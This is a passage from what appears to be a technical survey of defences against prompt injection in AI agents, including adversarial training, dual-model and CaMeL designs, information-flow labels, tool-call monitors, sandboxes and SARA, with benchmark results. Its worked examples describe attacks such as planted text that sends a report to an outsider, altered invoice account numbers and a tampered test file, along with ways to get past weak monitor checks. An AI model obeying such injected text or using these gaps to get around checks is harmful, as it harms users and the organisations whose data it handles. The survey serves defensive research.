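| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 10.0% |

These are the same 40 cases, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already worked in them on an undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore apply only to known weak spots in fairly small models.

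The attacker was also weak. It used a model with 4 billion parameters, had about 250 tries per case and received no instructions about PIPETTE. *The Attacker Moves Second* used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 tries. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 12.5% of cases in He and colleagues' test, compared with 96% in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The models and cases differed, so the attacker may not explain the whole gap, but the 10% success rate against PIPETTE could rise considerably with a stronger attacker.

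PIPETTE is also designed to let outside text supply the details of an action the user requested, so the payment to a fraudster's account listed on an altered invoice could pass both of its checks.

### What developers do now

Model developers commonly run automated attackers against their own agents before release and train on the attacks that work. He and colleagues cite Google's work on Gemini and OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser, which OpenAI calls continuous hardening. The developer of a browser agent, which may read text from any website, can repeat the process as new attacks appear. According to *AutoPI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by training against each other. Beutel and colleagues have also rewarded an automated attacker for both the variety and the success of its attacks.

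OpenAI has published some of its results from this kind of training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicting instructions from different sources, generating new attacks during training. The model's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also reached the top of an internal test that used a fixed set of injections against agents. *IH-Challenge* reports little loss of other abilities but warns that models can learn to score well by refusing too much.

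Generating attacks during training is promising because the attacker can adapt as the model improves. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's result is stronger than a score on fixed attacks alone because the 16 tests included attacks written by people. But with an average of 94.1%, some attacks still succeed, and an attacker can search for them.

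Vendors sometimes advertise how many successful attacks they have trained against. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking instead how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still completed its tasks.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Many people who plant injections will copy a known text from the internet, and most will not make hundreds of attempts on one agent. These defences stop many of the copied attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested fixed attacks on two small models. Spotlighting and a detector together reduced the share of attacks the models obeyed from 67% to 12% for one model and from 86% to zero for the other. A warning in the prompt reduced the rates only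 to 65% and 55%.

Users may hardly notice a well-made defence. In He and colleagues' tests, PIPETTE raised or lowered the average time per task on Qwen3-4B by about half a second. Detectors can disrupt an agent's work much more. In Nasr and colleagues' tests without attacks, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks with no detector, but only 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI.

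Training also helps where nobody can write a useful rule for other software to enforce. If a planted sentence makes an agent give a false summary of a contract, there may be no tool call to block. An assistant that answers customers' emails may need to write to new addresses, so a list of approved recipients would make it useless. In such cases the user depends on the model itself to ignore injected instructions.

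A success rate is an average over the attacks that testers chose, so a low rate doesn't stop an attacker from using one that works. Suppose training reduces the number of successful injections in a test set of 1,000 from 100 to one. The success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but anyone who finds the remaining injection can send it to every agent that runs on the same model.

Nasr and colleagues left out agents that choose their tool calls before reading any outside text, because in most of their test cases no injection could have changed those calls.

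## Can an agent be designed so that outside text cannot choose its actions?

An agent can choose all its tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text. Instructions planted in that text then cannot add a call, even if the model would have obeyed them. This makes the agent less useful, because it cannot choose new calls based on what it reads. Outside text can still put a wrong value into a correct call.

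### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes results around. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

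1. The privileged model proposes fetching the email and storing it as $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches and stores the email, but shows the privileged model only the name $VAR1.
3. The privileged model proposes that the quarantined model summarise $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

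If the email contains a request to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads that request, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list and then pass the answer to the privileged model.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. The summary can also deceive the user, for example by including a block of encoded text that contains private data, with instructions to paste it into a website.

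### Six ways to restrict an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, including Willison's. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design limits what the agent can do. In all six, once the agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

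- **Action-selector.** The model matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order, and never sees the result. Text returned by a tool therefore can't influence it. But the agent can't use the result of one action to choose the next.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The model lists its tool calls before it runs any of them. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry can't add a call, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The agent also can't change its plan when something unexpected happens.
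- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether the document is an invoice, and another step combines the answers. A malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice. The agent loses any information that doesn't fit into such a restricted answer.
- **Dual LLM.** This is Willison's pattern. The privileged model can pass hidden text from one tool to another, but it can't decide what to do next from what the text says.
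- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a whole program that calls tools and quarantined models. A program can handle more complicated work than a list of calls, but the model has to foresee every step, and the calendar entry can still rewrite the email.
- **Context-minimisation.** The harness removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. If a customer asks for a car price and tries to talk the chatbot into a discount, the system turns the request into a database search and deletes the request before the model writes its reply. The reply can't reflect anything the customer said that the search left out.

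Designers of narrow products have the most patterns to choose from. Among the ten example applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer could use any of four patterns. For a software engineering agent, they list only the dual LLM pattern.

### CaMeL and the quarterly report

Willison's pattern keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the tools, but outside text can still affect the values passed to those tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper, and proposed CaMeL, a system that tracks where every value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

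Take the request to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, whose address is in the user's contacts. From that request alone, CaMeL's privileged model might write a program like this:

```python
report = find_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=contacts["Alice"], attachment=report)
```

No model reads the report, so the planted request for a second copy has no effect. The program has only one line that sends email.

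The flaw in the two-model pattern appears when the agent needs something from inside the report. Suppose that Alice is not in the contacts and the user says that her address is on the last page:

```python
report = find_file("quarterly report")
text = read_file(report)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Alice's email address in this text",
    text,
    output_schema=EmailStr
)
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
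```

CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program. It has seen the user's request and the available tools, but nothing from the report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It accepts only a restricted version of the Python programming language.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. But the planted text could still make it return the outsider's address instead of Alice's.
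4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from a report that an outsider helped to write, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, which accepts only trusted recipients. The address is not trusted, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Under the original two-model pattern, the same program would have sent the report to the outsider. CaMeL's labels, which the paper calls "capabilities", mainly record where a value came from and who may see it. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which gave a program permission to use a particular file.

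CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a call that isn't in the program, and that no call runs with values that break the policy unless the user approves it. These guarantees hold however persuasive the text is, because the interpreter enforces them without using a model. CaMeL does not guarantee that the extracted address is Alice's, that a summary is accurate, or that the program does what the user meant.

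The guarantees also depend on the policies. Girrens and Wang note that somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and that a wrong or incomplete one weakens the protection. The CaMeL paper says prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users have to specify and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

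The CaMeL paper reports that the system solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are misleading, because the defended agent has to finish without any human approval, while the undefended one can make any call, as if a person had approved them all. Many real products that lack a design like CaMeL ask the user before every important action, so an agent with such a design could do more than they can without interrupting anyone.

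### Labels that spread

Information-flow control, the technique behind such labels, dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read the data.

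When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The result is untrusted if either source is, and only people who may read both sources may read it. Suppose Carol's agent summarises the quarterly report together with a budget:

Report = (U, {Alice, Ben, Carol})

Budget = (T, {Ben, Carol, Dev})

Summary = Report ⊔ Budget = (U ⊔ T, {Alice, Ben, Carol} ∩ {Ben, Carol, Dev}) = (U, {Ben, Carol})

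FIDES compares these labels with a policy before each tool call. One basic rule allows an important action only if the decision to take it and any argument that matters come from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only to people in that data's set of readers. Under the second rule, the agent could send the summary to Ben but not to Alice, who isn't allowed to read the budget. On its own, this rule would not stop a planted instruction from making the agent send Ben an unwanted email, but it would keep the contents from anyone not allowed to read them.

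The join rule is cautious because nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used. In an ordinary agent, where one model reads everything, the labels therefore cover the whole context and become stricter as it grows:

| Carol's agent adds | Label of that item | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's request | (T, anyone) | (T, anyone) |
| The budget | (T, {Ben, Carol, Dev}) | (T, {Ben, Carol, Dev}) |
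| The quarterly report | (U, {Alice, Ben, Carol}) | (U, {Ben, Carol}) |
| An email from Dev to Carol | (U, {Carol, Dev}) | (U, {Carol}) |

After reading the report, the agent can't make a payment or change a password, even if Carol asked it to at the start. After reading the email, it can't send any of this information to anyone but Carol. Nothing it reads later can loosen either restriction.

FIDES delays this by hiding data in variables, as Willison proposed, but it hides only data that would make the context's label stricter. The privileged model can still read trusted details, such as the date of a bank transaction, while a variable stands in for the transaction's description. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model process it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the privileged model read the contents, subject to the restrictions that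 follow.

FIDES can also use a quarantined model to answer a question about a text without showing the text to the privileged model, and can keep the answer very limited. If Carol wants a calendar entry whenever somebody requests a meeting, the privileged model needs to know only whether an email contains such a request. A yes or no is too short to carry a new instruction, so a policy might accept it even from an untrusted source. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use it to give the agent a different task.

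Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the user tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

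Hiding data restored some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except in the travel setting. The policy there allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not make the ordinary agent less useful, and GPT-4o often used FIDES's variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The label checks provided the security. A fixed attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent with no checks and 21 times against FIDES with its checks turned off. With checks on, its developers counted no successes against either agent. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded a few, which the developers discounted after manual review, in some cases because the attack had only altered a text. They had also marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company labelling its own data doesn't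 have a list of where attacks will come from.

FIDES's formal guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent opens a particular public web page only if a confidential document mentions a merger. No confidential text leaves the company, but the page's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. To prevent such leaks, FIDES would have to block almost every action with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything confidential, which its designers consider too restrictive.

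#### Asking the user less often

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. In earlier systems, the planning model had no information about the policies, so it often opened a variable unnecessarily and lost access to tools it needed. Prudentia includes the labels and policies in the planning model's instructions and requires the model to justify opening a variable.

The agent can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each call. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten. This is convenient, but if an outsider has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the agent may do that too.

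Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, the team measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without human approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action completed 24.3%. Adding label checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent could skip approval whenever the labels satisfied the policy. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The results indicate how often the agents would interrupt users in runs without attacks. They don't measure how well users would judge the requests, because the researchers assumed that a person would approve the right calls when asked.

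### Plans that span several requests

CaMeL and FIDES protect the work on a single request, but an agent with a memory can store a fraudster's account number during one request and use it in a later one. Girrens and Wang designed SPA to keep labels attached to stored data between requests. For each request, a model writes one complete plan in a small language with steps for retrieving stored results, calling tools, questioning a quarantined model, showing text to the user, branching and repeating. SPA checks the labels throughout the plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails this check, SPA ends the request, because a model allowed to retry could keep revising an unsafe plan until a version passed.

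SPA also covers some of the indirect influence that FIDES leaves out. If a plan includes a step like "if the email says the invoice is overdue, pay it", the payment gets the email's labels as well as those of its own arguments, because whether the payment happens depends on the email.

In the Acme example, SPA stores Monday's invoice details with the label "untrusted". On Tuesday, the planning model receives a short description of the stored item and the request that produced it, but not the account number or the malicious instruction. It can write a plan that retrieves the details and pays. SPA then restores the "untrusted" label and rejects the plan if the policy requires trusted input for payments. The fraudster gets nothing, but Acme would not get paid from a genuine invoice either, because both invoices have the same label.

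This happened often in the tests, which used the small model GPT-5.4 nano. When there was no attack, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checking but only 29.0% with it. On a version with linked requests, it completed 62.5% without label checking and 35.3% with it. About half the runs with label checking ended in a rejected plan, usually because an important action needed a value from outside text.

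Label checking lowered attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% of attacked runs for single requests, and from 0.3% to 0.2% for linked ones. Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all these attacks, because most of them planted instructions, which a fixed plan blocks. Few tested altered values or delayed effects, so the experiment measures the drawbacks of label checking much better than its benefits. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they need attacks designed for agents with memory.

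SPA has an optional mode that also protects against poisoned tool descriptions. The model makes up imaginary tools based on the user's request and plans with them, and the software then matches them to the installed tools. The software found no match in about three quarters of runs, and with label checking on, the agent completed only 6.7% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks.

### When the plan has to change

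The main objection to fixed plans, raised by Xiang and colleagues, is that many tasks depend on what the agent finds along the way. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the agent plans to fetch the figures from an address in the billing system. The system returns an error saying that a newer version has replaced that address. A useful agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call or give up.

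The problem is even clearer in programming. An agent that has to fix failing tests must read the error before it can decide what to change, and each change may produce a different error. A developer could add branches to the plan for a few likely problems, but nobody can list every problem in advance. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

Policies have the same difficulty. To find out why a service crashes, an agent may need to read a log file that nobody knew was relevant when the work began. A narrow policy would block that file, while one broad enough to allow every file the agent might need would protect very little.

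Hardly any AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan, so CaMeL's 77% success rate on them may greatly overstate how well it would work for an agent that repairs software, though it could be a fair guide for one that sends routine emails.

#### An architecture that allows replanning

Xiang and colleagues propose a system in which the plan and the policy can both change, but only after a check. For the sales chart, it would work like this:

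1. An orchestrator, normally a language model, writes a plan and a policy. The policy might allow the agent to read from the old billing address and nothing else.
2. An approver, which may also be a model, reviews both and can ask the user about anything unclear.
3. An executor turns the next step of the plan into a tool call.
4. A policy enforcer allows or blocks the call.
5. The billing system returns the error. The orchestrator proposes the new address and a matching change to the policy, and the approver reviews these before the work continues.

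The paper acknowledges the risk that untrusted data can now influence both what the agent plans to do and what it is allowed to do. If an outsider has altered the page that gives the new address, the orchestrator may propose contacting a server the outsider controls, along with a policy that permits it. CaMeL would have failed to produce the chart, but it would not have contacted that server.

To reduce the risk, the proposed design shows the approver only a short, structured description of the change, not the web page behind it. The approver then doesn't directly read any text planted on the page. This should stop crude attacks, such as one that adds sending an email to the task of making a sales chart. But an attacker's address can look as plausible as the real one, so the description alone may not show which is genuine. Checking the address against a list of the company's own servers would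 be more reliable.

Another proposal is to have a model write a specific check before the outside text arrives. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from that quarter's revenue cell in the table and ignore the page's paragraphs. Ordinary software then applies the check, so instructions in the text can't override it. An attacker who can change the number in the table could still give the agent a false figure.

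*Architecting Secure AI Agents* is a position paper and doesn't test the complete system. It acknowledges that using models for some security decisions rules out a full formal guarantee. The aim is to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones take substantial resources. This is a weaker security goal than CaMeL's, but it covers more of the tasks people want agents to do.

### Wrong values in a correct plan

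An attacker who can't change the plan can still try to change what passes through it. Whether this works depends on which values the policy checks:

| User's request | Value the attacker changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Send today's schedule to my manager | The body of the email | The right person receives false information |
| Summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague | The summary, which comes out empty or misleading | The email goes out if the policy checks only the recipient and the decision to send |
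| Pay Joe back for the flowers he bought | The price, which the agent looks up online | Joe receives too much if the policy checks only the recipient |
| Add a meeting if somebody has asked for one | The yes-or-no answer and the details | A false meeting appears if the policy accepts such answers |
| Pay the Acme invoice | The account number | A policy that requires a trusted recipient stops the payment, but it also stops payment from a genuine invoice |

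The payment to Joe is an example from Xiang and colleagues, who use it to criticise a CaMeL policy for AgentDojo's payment tool. The policy requires the recipient, but not the amount, to come from the user. It would also block payment of a genuine bill if the recipient's details came from the bill.

Requiring every value to be trusted would prevent all the errors in the table, but the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of an outside email. Strict rules of this kind are why SPA rejected so many legitimate plans. A more practical policy sets a separate rule for each value. For example, it might let the body of an email come from anywhere but require the recipient to come from the user or the company's address book. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the agent runs, for instance by allowing it to reorder a shirt only if the product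 number came from the customer's own order history.

For the Acme payment, the developer could have the plan take the account number from the company's supplier register and only the amount from the invoice:

```python
invoice = read_invoice("Acme, October")
account = supplier_register("Acme").account
pay(account=account, amount=invoice.total)
```

A fraudster who changes the account number on the invoice then achieves nothing, and genuine invoices still get paid. An inflated total would be accepted unless the agent also checked it against the original order.

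## Can each tool call be checked before it runs?

An agent that repairs software has to choose its next step from what it reads, so nobody can set its whole plan in advance. But the harness can inspect each call the model proposes and refuse to run it. The harness treats every call as an untrusted request and compares it with what the user has permitted, whether or not an attacker has fooled the model.

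Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks each tool call before it runs. Aljumaily and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every call, attackers must be unable to change it, and its code should be short enough for people to review. Bouras and colleagues point out that it must also be able to block a call before the call runs, so software that only records calls doesn't qualify.

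The monitor needs a policy for which calls to allow. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that has to send one report to Alice doesn't need permission to email everyone. An attacker may still turn the agent into a confused deputy, but the agent will have fewer permissions to misuse.

### One email, four checks

A user has asked the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. If the planted sentence works, the model also proposes emailing the report to an outside address. Aljumaily and colleagues compare four kinds of monitor, which would handle this second email differently.

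The simplest check is a tool allow-list, which names the tools the agent may use. It would stop the agent from deleting a file. But sending email is part of this job, so the allow-list lets the second email through.

The next two monitors check the arguments inside the call. The company might accept only recipients at its own domain, example.com. How much protection this gives depends on the code:

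```python
# Careless: looks only at the last letters of the address
allowed = address.endswith("example.com")

# Better: compares everything after the last @ sign
allowed = address.lower().rsplit("@", 1)[-1] == "example.com"
```

The careless version accepts an address at notexample.com, a different domain that an attacker could own, while the better version rejects it. But if the mail tool accepts several addresses in one string, even the better version will approve an outsider's address as long as Alice's comes last. A hardened check has to split the string and test every recipient. File paths and commands have similar problems, such as a path that leads outside its folder or a permitted command with a second one attached.

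The strictest monitor limits permissions to the user's task. Here it would allow one operation, sending file_318 to alice@example.com, and refuse every other email.

| Proposed call | Tool allow-list | Company addresses only, checked correctly | Task-bound permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report to Alice | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Send the report to the outsider | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
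| Send the report to Ben, a colleague the user didn't mention | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| Send the report to Alice with a false statement in the message | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the four monitors on 33 variants of harmful calls. The allow-list admitted 27, the careless argument checks 18, the hardened argument checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The test ran only the monitors' code, with no model involved. The variants came from the study's own set of tasks, so the proportions don't show how often real attackers would get through.

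### What happened with real models

The same study ran the monitors with two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents worked on 13 tasks with simulated tools. Each model faced 156 attack attempts with each monitor:

| Monitor | 1.5B: attacker's call proposed | 1.5B: attacker's goal carried out | 7B: attacker's call proposed | 7B: attacker's goal carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
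| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Careless argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The models were about as easy to fool with the task-bound monitor as without one, but the monitor stopped most of the resulting calls. It let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one, all in the same task. The agent had to report the pressure in an industrial system, and the planted text contained an instruction to write a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the monitor could not distinguish a true pressure reading from a false one. Since 12 successes out of 156 is one task in 13, the attack in this task apparently worked on the larger model every time.

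Hardening the argument checks made almost no difference in these runs because the attacks were static, meaning the attacker never varied an address or a file path to look for gaps. In a separate simulation, the attacker did vary them and had up to 25 attempts. The attack success rate was then 84.6% against the careless checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones.

The task-bound monitor was almost bound to do well because the researchers used the same list of permitted actions to write its policy and to decide what counted as a violation. The experiment shows that a harness can enforce a complete policy even when the model behind it is easily fooled, but not that anyone can write such a policy for an ordinary office request.

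A simulation gives some idea of how much gaps in the policy could matter. The researchers assumed that a fully compromised model tried every attack in their set, and they rated the worst resulting action in each run from 0 to 10. The average rating was 0.69 with a complete task-bound policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 5.32 when that chance was 40%.

On the larger model, spotlighting with a detector stopped every static attack, and the task-bound monitor did worse. But rewording an attack can't get an outsider's address past a monitor that accepts only Alice's address.

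When nobody was attacking, the larger model completed 99% of its tasks with or without the monitor. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because without it the model often made unauthorised calls.

### Where a task's permissions come from

Writing a policy by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the task. CapScope, a system for coding agents by Bouras and colleagues, has a model draft the policy instead. This model is separate from the agent and reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a list of permissions before the agent opens any file, so injected text can't add to the list later.

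CapScope also divides the permissions among agents. In the earlier example of a tampered test file, the test output contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. Fixing the failing tests requires editing source code, so a single policy for the whole job must allow such edits. CapScope lets one agent run the tests and another edit the code, so the agent that reads the tampered output can't replace the key.

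The researchers compared four sets of permissions on five small repair tasks in Python, with planted text in five different places. Each set had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack was carried out | Runs in which the repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Everything except a fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
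| One task-specific policy for all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list of dangerous actions was nearly useless because the planted requests were for ordinary project work, such as running a local utility. Agents took more than twice as long with CapScope as they did without restrictions, partly because they often repeated a call after the harness blocked it.

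All three successful attacks on CapScope started in AGENTS.md, a file the main agent normally reads. An agent can still receive a broader permission than it needs, and injected text can influence how the main agent describes a subtask, which affects the permissions the harness grants. The predicted permissions can also be too narrow. In two runs they didn't include editing the source code, so the repair failed. The experiment used one model and small projects, and predicting the permissions for a large redesign would be much harder.

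Lim and colleagues' system, SPILLWAY, relies on the labelled fields in tool results rather than a prediction for each task. It normally accepts a recipient if the user named that person, or if a tool for reading data returned the address in a field meant for identities, such as an email's sender. An address that appears only in the body of a message doesn't qualify unless one of a few fixed exceptions applies. The agent can therefore reply to somebody who has written to the user, but usually can't write to an address that somebody merely mentioned.

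SPILLWAY sent nothing to an attacker's target in 2,847 runs attacked with AgentDojo's standard message, across three models. Part of that result comes from a filter whose rules recognise the benchmark's attack template. But the recipient check also stopped every attack on one of the models without the filter. The check can miss an attacker who emails the user directly, because the sender field then contains the attacker's genuine address. Planted text can also still change what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

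### What a permitted call can still do

A monitor checks a call as the model wrote it, but running the call may do much more than its text shows. Bouras and colleagues give the example of pytest, a program that runs a project's tests. Pytest has to load the project's own code to do this, so a stranger who has altered that code can do anything pytest has permission to do. The monitor receives only a request to run the tests, which is what the user wanted.

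So developers also limit the environment a call runs in. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that contains only the files the job needs. A scoped credential is a password or key that works only for certain operations. Limits on outgoing connections restrict which computers the agent's programs can contact.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The tests run on a copy of the project, with no access to the user's other files | Harm to anything inside the sandbox, or to other systems that later use the altered code |
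| Scoped credential | The agent's key can read one folder and expires after an hour | Any misuse within its scope; permission to send email, for example, usually covers every recipient |
| Limit on outgoing connections | The agent can contact only the company's servers and one package library | Data theft through a permitted site that passes information on, as Microsoft Teams did in the Copilot attack |

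These limits work best in combination. Altered code can't send anything out if the tests run in a sandbox without a network connection, and it can't steal a publishing key from a sandbox that doesn't hold one. Cline's issue-reading agent held no publishing key, but it shared a cache with a job that did, so a developer has to check what leaves a sandbox as well as what it contains.

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several limits. Before the first tool call, the system turns the user's request into rules about tools, file locations and network destinations, which the user confirms. It then runs calls that the rules allow, blocks those they forbid and asks the user about the rest. It also removes recognisable secrets, such as access keys, from a call's arguments. That wouldn't protect the quarterly report, because confidential business text has no standard format to recognise.

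Zhao and colleagues report that CLAWGUARD stopped every attack on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, but their models had already resisted at least 92.78% of those attacks without it. On three other benchmarks, which cover poisoned tools and skills, they report average defence rates from 86.67% to 94.21%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also tested CLAWGUARD on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and measured attack success rates of 4.54% and 7.00%. Differences in the models and attack messages may explain why some attacks succeeded in this test but none did in Zhao and colleagues' AgentDojo test.

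### What a tool result can and cannot authorise

None of these limits determines how an agent may use information it finds during a task. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* distinguishes between using that information to fill in a requested detail and using it to expand the agent's authority, and proposes a system called SARA to enforce the distinction.

SARA first turns the user's request into a contract. For the quarterly report, the contract would permit sending one document to Alice. A tool result may supply details needed to do that, such as the identifier file_318, but it may never add an operation, a recipient, a wider permission or another outside effect.

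As the agent works, SARA keeps two records. The first lists actions that outside text has suggested. A separate model reads each tool result on its own, without the user's request, and decides whether the text urges an action that one of the agent's tools could perform. If the report asks for a copy to be sent to an outside address, SARA records that address as a suggested recipient. It doesn't record an address that appears only in a list of contacts.

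The second record lists calls that SARA allowed and that ran successfully, with their results. It lets the agent use file_318 later, because the identifier came from a search that served the user's request.

Once outside text has suggested any action, SARA fully reviews every later call that has a side effect. It asks whether the call fits the user's goal (G), whether earlier legitimate steps led to it (C), and whether each argument has an acceptable source (A). The call runs only if all three answers are yes:

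Allowed = G and C and A

In the email to Alice, the recipient comes from the user's request and the file comes from the successful search. The second email fails the check because its recipient comes only from the planted text.

An attacker could try to make a suggested value look legitimate by making it appear again. Suppose the agent searches the company directory for the outsider's address and gets the reply that no contact has that address. The search was harmless and ran successfully, so the address now appears in the second record too. If SARA counted that as support, a search that didn't find the outsider would help to authorise sending them the report. SARA's No-History-Promotion rule therefore prevents a value suggested by outside text from gaining permission merely because it appears again. The user can still authorise the address by naming it.

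The paper tested SARA with four standard ways of wording an injection:

| Model and benchmark | Attack success without SARA | Attack success with SARA | Ordinary tasks completed without SARA | Ordinary tasks completed with SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 72.46% | 66.67% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 65.01% | 56.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 87.68% | 81.16% |
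| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 78.96% | 67.14% |

Attacks therefore succeeded in at most 0.63% of attacked runs in the main tests, though the rate reached 1.75% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. CaMeL had a lower attack success rate than SARA in three of the four settings above, but it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed much more in all four. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

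Removing No-History-Promotion from SARA raised attack success with GPT-4o mini from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn. Removing the final check on arguments raised it to 2.49% and 2.73%. Removing the record of successful calls didn't make attacks easier, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by about 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn, because the agents could no longer justify using details they had properly looked up.

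SARA provides much less certainty than a rule that accepts only Alice's address, because it relies on models to interpret both the user's request and the outside text. If the first model fails to notice that a document urges an action, the full review may never begin. An altered invoice might not trigger the review either. According to the paper, SARA offers no formal guarantee and does not cover attacks that work only by changing data. The paper's tests used fixed attack wordings, so the 0.63% figure is a poor guide to adaptive attacks.

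### When a model can be the judge

Some checks are hard to write in ordinary code. If a user asks the agent to send the report to "the people working on the merger", checking the call requires deciding whether Ben is one of them. A second model can decide this, but the danger of relying on it depends on what its answer can change.

Let R mean that fixed rules allow a call, and J that the judge approves it. A developer can use the judge to veto calls that the rules would allow:

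Run = R and J

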